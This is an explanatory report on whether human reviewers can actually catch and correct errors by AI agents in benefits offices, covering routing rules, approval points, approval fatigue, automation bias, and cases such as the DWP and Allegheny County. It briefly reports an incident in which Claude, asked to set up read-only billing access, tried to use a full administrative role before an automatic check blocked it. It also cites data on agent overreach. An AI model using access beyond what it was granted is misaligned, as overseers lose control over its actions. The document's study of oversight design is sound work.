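A single feature of the job can affect several conditions. Time pressure may leave a reviewer unable to understand a case or, at the extreme, unable to override the result in time. Having to justify their conduct may make reviewers more careful. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if reviewers have to file a report only when they override, they may approve a result they doubt because they cannot think of a good explanation for changing it.

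Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this account, a caseworker who could not have learned about the overdue wages is not responsible for the wrong award, even if the caseworker's name is on the letter.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with the whole system, including the people who design and use it. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended their account for other systems too. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if these changed. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them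 responsible for its effects.

Their example of failed tracking is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The housing agent made a similar mistake when it used the latest income record in place of usual income. The two figures are the same for tenants with steady wages, so the office could process many correct awards before the difference appeared.

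Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A housing office could have the same problem if its system owners rely on caseworkers to catch errors and the caseworkers believe the agent rarely makes any.

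These two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same office. A system can meet the tracking condition by following the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of the person who operates it. The Dutch system for speeding fines could therefore be under meaningful human control even though no official can reduce a fine because a road sign was missing, since the legislature decided that this should not count. A caseworker might meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for one file while nobody in the agency understands how the AI agent treats the rest. Those conditions are more useful for determining who can change a particular award, while tracking and tracing are more useful for judging whether people control the process as a whole.

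Baum and colleagues argue that tracking is harder to achieve with AI agents than with human subordinates, because an agent can follow an immediate instruction but miss the broader purposes behind it. Human subordinates learn these purposes through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues want people to set an AI agent's rules, values and conditions for escalation before it starts, and to revise them after inspecting its work.

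### Three premises behind the veto

Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop imply that this person has a veto. Baum and Laux (2026) partly support this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, where they compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. A caseworker at the gate can at least hold a letter back. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that a gate people routinely pass provides no oversight.

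For the veto to correct a wrong decision, three premises have to hold:

- The wrong case reaches a person in time. Call the share of wrong decisions for which this is true *r*.
- The person sees that it is wrong. Call the share of those cases in which this happens *d*.
- The person can act, and the change holds. Call the share of the noticed errors for which this is true *a*.

Gaube and colleagues list similar preconditions. Reviewers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be capable of intervening, and the circumstances must allow them to do so.

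The share of errors that people correct is r × d × a. This formula is bookkeeping and does not come from a published model. Multiplying is correct even if the three shares influence each other, because each share is calculated only from the cases that remain after the previous step.

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to make 100,000 decisions a month, and 4,000 of them are wrong. The agent sends 10,000 cases to reviewers, including 1,600 of the wrong ones.

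| Step | Share | Errors remaining at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a wrong decision | | 4,000 |
| The case reaches a reviewer in time | r = 0.4 | 1,600 |
| The reviewer sees that it is wrong | d = 0.5 | 800 |
| The reviewer changes it and the change holds | a = 0.75 | 600 |

People correct 600 of the 4,000 errors, or 15%, and the other 3,400 wrong decisions take effect. The result is low because the three shares are multiplied together, although none of them looks alarming by itself. The agent even selects cases fairly well, since a random 10,000 would have contained only about 400 errors.

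Even if reviewers caught every error they saw and their changes always held, they would correct only 1,600 errors, because the other 2,400 never reach them. Requiring approval for all 100,000 decisions would raise r to 1, but if the same reviewers then had so little time for each file that d fell to 0.2, they would still correct only 15% of the errors.

The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers can do. Of the 10,000 cases they see, 8,400 are already right. If reviewers wrongly changed 5% of these and the changes were not reversed, they would create 420 new errors, and the net gain would shrink from 600 decisions to 180. The formula also counts an error of €5 the same as one of €180 a month. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so an agency following their definition would also need to know how severely each error harms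 the person affected.

### What an override rate leaves out

An agency is more likely to know its *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the system's result. A rate of 5% might seem to show that the system is good and that reviewers pay attention. Yet very different situations produce it:

| Of 1,000 reviewed cases | Wrong results from the system | Changes by reviewers | Wrong results afterwards |
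|---|---|---|---|
| The system is 95% right and reviewers are perfect | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The system is 70% right and reviewers catch a sixth of its errors | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| The system is 95% right and reviewers change only correct results | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A higher override rate is not necessarily better either. In the agency with 100,000 decisions, the 600 corrections are 6% of the 10,000 cases reviewed. Adding the 420 harmful changes would raise the rate to 10.2%. The rate also leaves out the 90,000 cases that never reached a reviewer.

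Aghion and Tirole saw a related problem in counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal, so a powerful superior may rarely have to overrule anyone. Overrides of an AI agent could likewise become rare if its system owners rewrite the instructions each time reviewers object. A falling override rate could mean either that reviewers have influence or that they have given up.

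To tell these situations apart, an agency has to know which decisions were wrong. It could draw a random sample from all its decisions, including those that no one reviewed, and ask experienced officials to work through each case again. They should do this before seeing the agent's result, because people who see it first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, as Sterz and colleagues explain. In a sample of 5,000 cases from this agency, the officials would expect to find about 200 errors by the agent, of which reviewers had seen 80 and corrected 30.

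*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that companies and ministries record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was. An override rate leaves out the last two. With that information, an investigator could at least ask whether the person who approved a wrong award had any way to change it.

### Three hard cases

Some reviewers have never overridden anything because the system has not yet made a mistake in their cases. They can still have an effective override, since the definition concerns what a person is able to do. Baum and Laux discuss someone who watches a system carefully and decides not to step in. If the system did not need that person's approval, watching did not change the result, but the person would have prevented a bad one. From the outside, this reviewer looks the same as one who approves everything without reading it. An agency can tell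 them apart by giving both a file with a known error, provided it keeps any wrong decision from reaching a real claimant.

A reviewer may be able to delay a decision but not change it. Suppose the caseworker can hold the warehouse worker's letter for five days, after which the system sends it anyway. By the definition, this is not an effective override, because the €300 award still takes effect. If a supervisor can correct the award and regularly does so within the five days, the two have an effective override together, though neither has one alone. The value of a delay also depends on the decision. Delaying a cut in benefits lets a tenant keep the money for a few more days, whereas delaying a first award leaves the tenant with nothing. For the same reason, if a caseworker can refuse to approve €300 but cannot enter €480, the refusal does not help the worker.

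The third case is a change that another system undoes. The caseworker corrects the award to €480, and the screen confirms it. That night the payment system fetches the latest income record from the tax authority, recalculates the award and restores €300. The office's log shows an override, but the worker still receives €300. Reviewers in the larger agency noticed 200 errors that they failed to correct. If all 200 corrections had been undone this way, the log would show 800 overrides, of which only 600 held. Zouridis and colleagues found a milder version in the Dutch systems where staff could attach a note to a withdrawn decision but could not delete the decision.

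Shi and DiFranzo recommend following a single action from the original permission to its repair, because one missing connection breaks the chain. For the warehouse worker, that means following the correction as far as the bank account. Whoever can stop the payment system from restoring the old figure has an effective override here, and that person may never have seen the worker's file.

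## Which cases reach a person, and at what point

A caseworker cannot correct a decision they never see. In an agency that decides thousands of cases a month, a *routing rule*, usually written by the system owners, determines which cases a person sees. *Escalation* happens when the agent or a junior reviewer hands a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. The veto relies first on the premise that routing and escalation bring wrong decisions to a person in time.

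### Rules for choosing cases

The simplest routing rule sends every case to a person. No wrong award goes out without review, but the office has to pay staff to read them all.

Sending only fixed categories of cases to a person takes less staff time. An office might require approval for every refusal and let awards go out automatically, much as the Dutch child benefit system left international cases to officials. This misses errors in the categories that the office thought safe. The warehouse worker's €300 is an award, so the letter goes out unread, although the worker loses €180 a month. If the agent also sorts the applications, a case that needs approval will also miss review if the agent files it as one that doesn't.

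A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the decisions can expect to see only 1% of the wrong ones, so random sampling is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. If 40 of 1,000 randomly drawn decisions are wrong, the error rate among all decisions is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. This estimate includes errors nobody thought to look for, as long as the reviewers recognise them.

Other offices send a case to a person when a score crosses a threshold. A *risk* score estimates how likely a claim is to have a particular problem, often an overpayment. A score for overpayments will not catch the case of the warehouse worker, whom the office is about to underpay. A *confidence* score estimates how likely the agent's own result is to be right. The office might review every case below 90%, but it would then miss wrong results with higher scores.

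A threshold can work well and still leave most errors unreviewed, as in the agency with 100,000 decisions a month. About one in six of the cases its reviewers saw was wrong, compared with one in 38 of the rest. At six minutes a case, a reviewer takes about 38 minutes to reach a wrong decision among the selected cases and nearly four hours among the rest. It makes sense for a manager to assign staff to the selected cases, even though the other group is so large that it contains more of the errors.

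An office can also require approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending a letter. The agent made its mistake about the worker's income while reading a record, a step that needs no approval because it changes nothing. Who judges what is reversible also matters, because the office can make up an underpayment three months later, but by then the tenant may have lost the flat.

The last option is to let the agent decide when to ask a person. This takes few resources and can bring up problems that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. It fails when the agent makes a mistake with high confidence, because it then doesn't escalate the case.

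### Learning to defer

Before language-model agents existed, computer scientists studied when a system should pass a case to a person, under the name *learning to defer*. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) objected to systems that pass on a case whenever their confidence is low, since the person may be no more accurate, or may be biased. They trained a model to take the person's likely performance into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a training method that approaches the best possible rule as the amount of data grows.

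Let *m* be the chance that the model is right about a given case, and *h* the chance that the person is right. If review were free, the best rule would be to defer to the person when *h* is greater than *m*. If a wrong decision costs *L* and a review costs *c*, the office should defer when (*h* − *m*) × *L* is greater than *c*.

Two invented files show how this differs from a confidence threshold:

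| | Model is right (*m*) | Reviewer is right (*h*) | 90% confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed tenant with chaotic records | 70% | 60% | Sends it to the reviewer | Leaves it with the model |
| Employee with one unusual month | 95% | 99% | Leaves it with the model | Sends it to the reviewer |

In the second file, an error of €180 a month costs the tenant €2,160 over a year. The reviewer is four percentage points more likely to decide correctly, which is worth about €86, far more than the €4 the review costs. Under the confidence threshold, however, the reviewer checks the first file instead, where the review does more harm than good.

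The rule is hard to apply in a benefits office. To estimate *m* and *h*, the office needs past cases for which it knows both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer, but it usually doesn't know the correct answer. The estimate of *m* also has to match the model's true accuracy on similar files. If no one has discovered that the agent misreads overdue wages, the estimate for the warehouse worker's file will be too high and the file will stay with the agent. Both papers also dealt with models that assign a case to a class, as in a diagnosis. An agent takes many steps, so the office has to decide at which steps to defer to a person.

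### Whether agents know when to ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework, software for building agents, already lets an agent hand a case to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. How well this works depends on whether the agent's confidence is low in the cases that need a person.

Much of the available evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped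 because a request was vague or incomplete (13%) and to get approval before an action (11%).

So the agent responds to difficulty, but these figures count only the questions it asked. Nobody knows how many more it should have asked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident within the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. It did not stop itself, but a separate automatic check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

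The housing agent's mistake is of this kind. The warehouse worker's income record had no gap, so the agent saw nothing to ask about.

### Where the approval point sits

A case can reach a person and still reach them too late. The housing office puts its approval on the finished letter, after the agent has gathered the evidence and dealt with the applicant. It could have put it elsewhere:

| Approval point | What the caseworker can still change | What has already happened |
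|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Which records it will use and how many months it will count | Nothing |
| Before it writes to the tenant or the employer | The message, and whether to send it | The agent has chosen some of the evidence |
| Before the letter goes out | The award and the wording | The agent has sent its messages and shared data |
| After the first payment | Later payments | The tenant has received the wrong amount |

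The caseworker can reject a letter before it goes out but cannot recall an e-mail the agent has already sent. If the agent asked the employer about the overdue wages, the employer now knows that the worker applied for benefit. If it gave another tenant seven days to send payslips, that tenant may have given up before any official opened the file.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record comes too late for real consent. They would concentrate human attention before serious changes that are hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and wherever an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. The last criterion excludes few actions in a benefits office, because almost everything the agent does there affects an applicant.

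Developers have placed requests for human approval at different points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes software that pauses at every use of a tool and software that bundles related actions into one request. A third group, which includes OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, lets the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and interrupts only when an action would cross the boundary. A housing office could copy this by letting the agent calculate and draft freely but stopping it before each e-mail. The caseworker would then control what leaves the office, but the agent would still choose a single month's income inside the sandbox, without asking for approval.

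*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. Routine, reversible steps, such as reading files, go ahead automatically. Medium-risk steps produce a notice that the user can look at later. Irreversible, risky or costly steps wait for approval. The guide adds that software can learn the thresholds from the user's behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches no longer has to approve them. The danger is that users who approve requests without looking at them will also lose the approval step.

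*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes another gap, created by approving steps separately. An agent may have permission to read a tenant's medical certificate and to write to landlords. Each action is acceptable by itself, but a message to the landlord that mentions the illness is not. A reviewer who sees only "send message to landlord" has little reason to object. The paper proposes an approval screen that links the request to earlier actions and explains their combined consequence.

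People may pay more attention to approvals requested before work begins. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. The comparison is rough because most single actions are harmless, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, a caseworker could most easily have noticed the words "use latest monthly income" in a plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, also suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting. An office with 100,000 cases a month could not discuss a plan for each, but it could approve one plan for a whole class of applications, which would leave the choice to the system owner.

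### Minutes per case

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a month and escalates 10,000 of them to a reviewer. If each review takes 6 minutes, the escalated cases take 1,000 hours a month. If a full-time employee has 140 hours a month for reviewing, the office needs about 7 reviewers. It would need about 71 to review all 100,000 decisions with the same care.

Now suppose escalations triple to 30,000. The system owners may have lowered the threshold after a scandal, or more people may be applying because AI helps them write their claims. With the same seven reviewers, each case gets 2 minutes. In that time a reviewer can read the agent's summary but probably not three months of payslips.

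The office could instead keep to 6 minutes and let the cases wait. The queue would grow by 20,000 a month, and after three months it would contain six months' work. Wrong decisions would still reach a person eventually, but only after the rent was due. Or the system owners could quietly raise the threshold again, so that fewer cases reached a person.

These pressures also undermine learning to defer. An office that measured its reviewers' accuracy, *h*, when they had 6 minutes a case will overestimate it when they have only 2. The rule will then keep sending them cases on which they are no longer more accurate than the agent.

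A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) recommends settling four things before deployment: what triggers a human review, what information the reviewer needs, what authority the reviewer has, and what happens if no reviewer is available. The fourth is easy to forget and often determines the result. If a letter goes out after five days without a response from the reviewer, an overloaded office approves it by default. If the office holds the letter until someone responds, a tenant with a correct award has to wait for it. Holding the letter is usually kinder when it would cut benefits. For a first award, the office could pay a provisional amount and correct it later.

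### What programmers do with approval prompts

Programmers are the largest group of people who have approved an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of the prompts. Careful users might approve about as many if most commands were harmless, so users' settings are better evidence of how closely they review commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

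People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

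That seems plausible, although the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The method also requires someone at the screen, so nobody could interrupt an agent that processes benefit applications overnight.

People were also involved less often in complex tasks. Among actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It classed only 0.8% of all actions as irreversible, so if an office required approval only for those, more than 99% of the agent's actions would run without approval.

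Some users regret turning off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged the command.

Letting users write their own routing rules may not help prevent overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared users who wrote such rules with users in human-in-the-loop and automatic set-ups. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group and 19 points less than the automatic group. Only 16 participants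 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is plausible, though, because people writing rules have to foresee dangerous actions, which is harder than recognising one on the screen.

Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has by default used a second AI system to check each action for most individual and team subscribers. The second system allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

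Anthropic based this partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has a financial interest in the result, because it sells the product and profits when agents run for longer, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session suggests that an office that asks its reviewers to approve everything may get less scrutiny of the cases that matter.

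Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An automatic check is also easier to build for a command that deletes a database than for an award that is €180 too low, because the command is recognisably dangerous, while the award looks normal until someone compares it with the tenant's earlier payslips.

Most of this evidence concerns software. Nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled across its customers' agents were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, and usually suffers the consequences of a careless approval. In a benefits office, those consequences fall on the tenant, who isn't asked to approve the agent's steps. The figures from programmers don't show whether caseworkers would be more careful because the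 stakes for others are high, or less careful because the stakes for themselves are low.

Records of an agent's actions could show where routing has failed, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited those actions. How much freedom developers gave an agent depended far more on the developer than on the type of work, and the paper recommends that teams agree on common rules.

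### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The department says staff will make all decisions.

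On 9 October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of the referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

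The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff decides what follows. But being selected is already a burden for claimants, who may have to find and send documents.

The reviews belong to a programme called Targeted Case Review, which the department set up in 2022. Stevens, in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, explains that it built on earlier work to recheck 900,000 awards made while the department had relaxed its checks during the pandemic. It has since grown fast, as DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows:

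| Financial year | Reviews completed | Share of claims found incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% |

One would expect the share to fall if the department started with the most doubtful claims, but other causes are possible. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4% to 9.7% of spending in the last of these years, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the NAO, the United Kingdom's public spending auditor. The auditor also noted that the 20% was below what the department had expected.

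In 2024–25, about 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. This is the best argument for the model, since better selection would spare many of these people a review and find more errors with the same staff. The department aimed to have the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025. If all of them had worked 140 hours a month for the whole year, each review would have taken about eleven hours on average. The true figure is lower because the department was still recruiting, but it is probably far above the 6 minutes in the example above. At eleven hours a case, the seven reviewers in that example would finish about 90 cases a month instead of 10,000.

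An earlier model flagged suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years, staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model had identified as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million. That is at most about £700 each. Judging how freely staff disagreed with the model would also require the number of flagged requests they accepted. The department's own data showed that its machine learning model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, according to Big Issue, a magazine that campaigns on poverty.

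A reviewer who clears a wrongly selected claimant effectively overrides the model on the payment, but the claimant has still gone through a review. If the model selects too many people born abroad, only someone who compares selections across groups can see the pattern, because each reviewer sees only individual files. Reviewers also cannot act on claims the model does not select. The programme counts underpaid claims as incorrect too, but a model trained mainly on overpayments would tend to miss them.

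The system described in November only selects claims, so it is not an agent under Rystrøm and colleagues' typology. It also looks for errors in people's claims, whereas an agency that lets an AI agent decide claims would have to look for errors in the agent's decisions. That is harder if the agent's own confidence determines which decisions the agency checks.

### When an agency says it has no reviewers

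Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the United States Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because staff cuts had left too few resources. Rojas wants agents to do the work and then report back to people, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

Rojas would require that agents have minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency would also need a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks, a "demilitarized zone" (a buffer between internal and outside systems), and continuous monitoring of its networks and tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop and stressed that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

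Rojas was speaking as a security specialist about government IT, where his conditions make sense. An agent with minimal privileges can do less damage, even when nobody is watching it. But the same conditions would leave most errors in benefit decisions uncorrected. The housing agent needs permission to read income records and propose awards, and it still underpays the warehouse worker with only those permissions. Network monitoring would not reveal the error, because the agent is acting within its permissions.

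The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) offers more modest advice for agencies in this position. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published it for state and local governments. One of its four principles is oversight and ownership, and another is an accessible audit trail. It says small teams may not meet every goal, and advises them to start with the goals that matter most for their agent's risks, write down what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. A housing office that followed this advice would have to record that no one reads awards before they go out. Its managers could then decide whether to fund a monthly review of 1,000 random cases, which would take one reviewer about 100 hours at 6 minutes per case.

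## Whether reviewers notice that the agent is wrong

Suppose the routing rule has worked, and the warehouse worker's file is open on a caseworker's screen before the letter goes out. The veto depends on whether the caseworker notices that €300 is wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether people notice errors made by automated systems, first with pilots in automated cockpits and later with doctors, judges and officials. Most of these people received an alarm, a score or a short recommendation, much less than the finished file an AI agent produces.

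Two habits can stop a reviewer from noticing an error. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Selective adherence* means following a machine's advice only when it agrees with what one already believes. Some people have the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, and disregard a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment.

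*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a caseworker never opens the payslips because the agent raised no concern. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

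A single approval does not reveal which habit produced it. To tell them apart, researchers can give people wrong advice and vary whether it suits their beliefs. Imagine caseworkers who suspect that warehouse workers hide part of their income. An award that is too low fits the suspicion, and one that is too high goes against it. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Approve an award that is too low | Approve an award that is too high |
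|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 80% | 80% |
| Selective adherence | 80% | 30% |
| Careful checking | 20% | 20% |

Researchers can also tell people that the same advice came from a human expert. If people follow it just as readily, they are deferring to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

The distinction matters to an agency that wants to add a second reviewer. If the staff have automation bias, the second reviewer will tend to approve the same errors as the first. If they adhere selectively, a colleague with different beliefs may catch some of those errors, but everyone will miss an error that fits a prejudice the whole office shares.

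### Advice that matches an official's own view

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made both comparisons in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more readily than the second, so the experiment gave no sign of automation bias.

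The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

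The comparison with a human expert doesn't show whether people follow a machine too often, because people who follow the two equally may still follow both too often. A wrong figure affects the warehouse worker in the same way whether or not the caseworker would have trusted it as much from a colleague.

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a task from their own work. In 2021, 124 officers completed 294 short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two locations from which to cut off the suspects' escape. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location police would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. Some officers received advice that matched this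 judgment and others received advice that contradicted it, with or without a short explanation.

The officers rated how much they trusted the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice that matched their judgment averaged about 5.25, and advice that contradicted it about 4.87. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. The explanations had no significant effect. Advice that contradicted the officers' judgment scored lower even with an explanation (4.98) than advice that matched it without one (5.26).

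The gap is small, and officers still trusted advice they disagreed with more than they distrusted it. Neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment could measure whose advice officers believed but not how many errors they noticed. The results do suggest, as Selten and colleagues conclude, that officials can correct a faulty system to some extent, but will miss mistakes they share with it and may reject fair advice because it surprises them.

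The officers were also new to the system. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable machines. Staff at a benefits office that has used a reliable agent for three years might therefore check its work less than the officers did.

### Professionals who knew that the system could discriminate

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers are more careful once they know what is wrong with a system. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 people to play applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much to repay after investing a loan. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results.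 The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of them worked without AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic, which is a clearer warning than most agencies would give their reviewers.

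Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yet the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one.

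The Commission's own summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because advice that rarely changes a decision can still add up to discrimination if it consistently favours one group. If the advice changes one in twenty of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, always in the man's favour, men get 50 more jobs.

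Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion and see no automation bias in it. They also found a kind of selective adherence. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to choose applicants they already preferred, and followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. In follow-up interviews, the professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for better guidance on when to override. They did not seem willing to challenge their employers' guidelines. A caseworker whose office wants to keep spending down might therefore notice that an award looks low and still not override it.

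Practice may not help reviewers much either. In an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, cited in Walter (2023), participants could not identify and improve wrong algorithmic recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes what may be the same experiment. It reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of working with it.

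### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence about real decisions. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

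For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

They found that workers often investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the differences were large:

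| | Share of cases investigated | Share of investigated cases in which the county offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that workers had good reasons, since the social workers who visited these families usually agreed that the families needed help. For cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score barely affected the rate of investigation, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

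Workers did less well when a score was too high. Across most of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. The rates differed only at the top, where workers investigated 57% of cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They did not necessarily notice an error in the other 43%, since they also closed 34% of all labelled cases, perhaps because the county had recently investigated the family.

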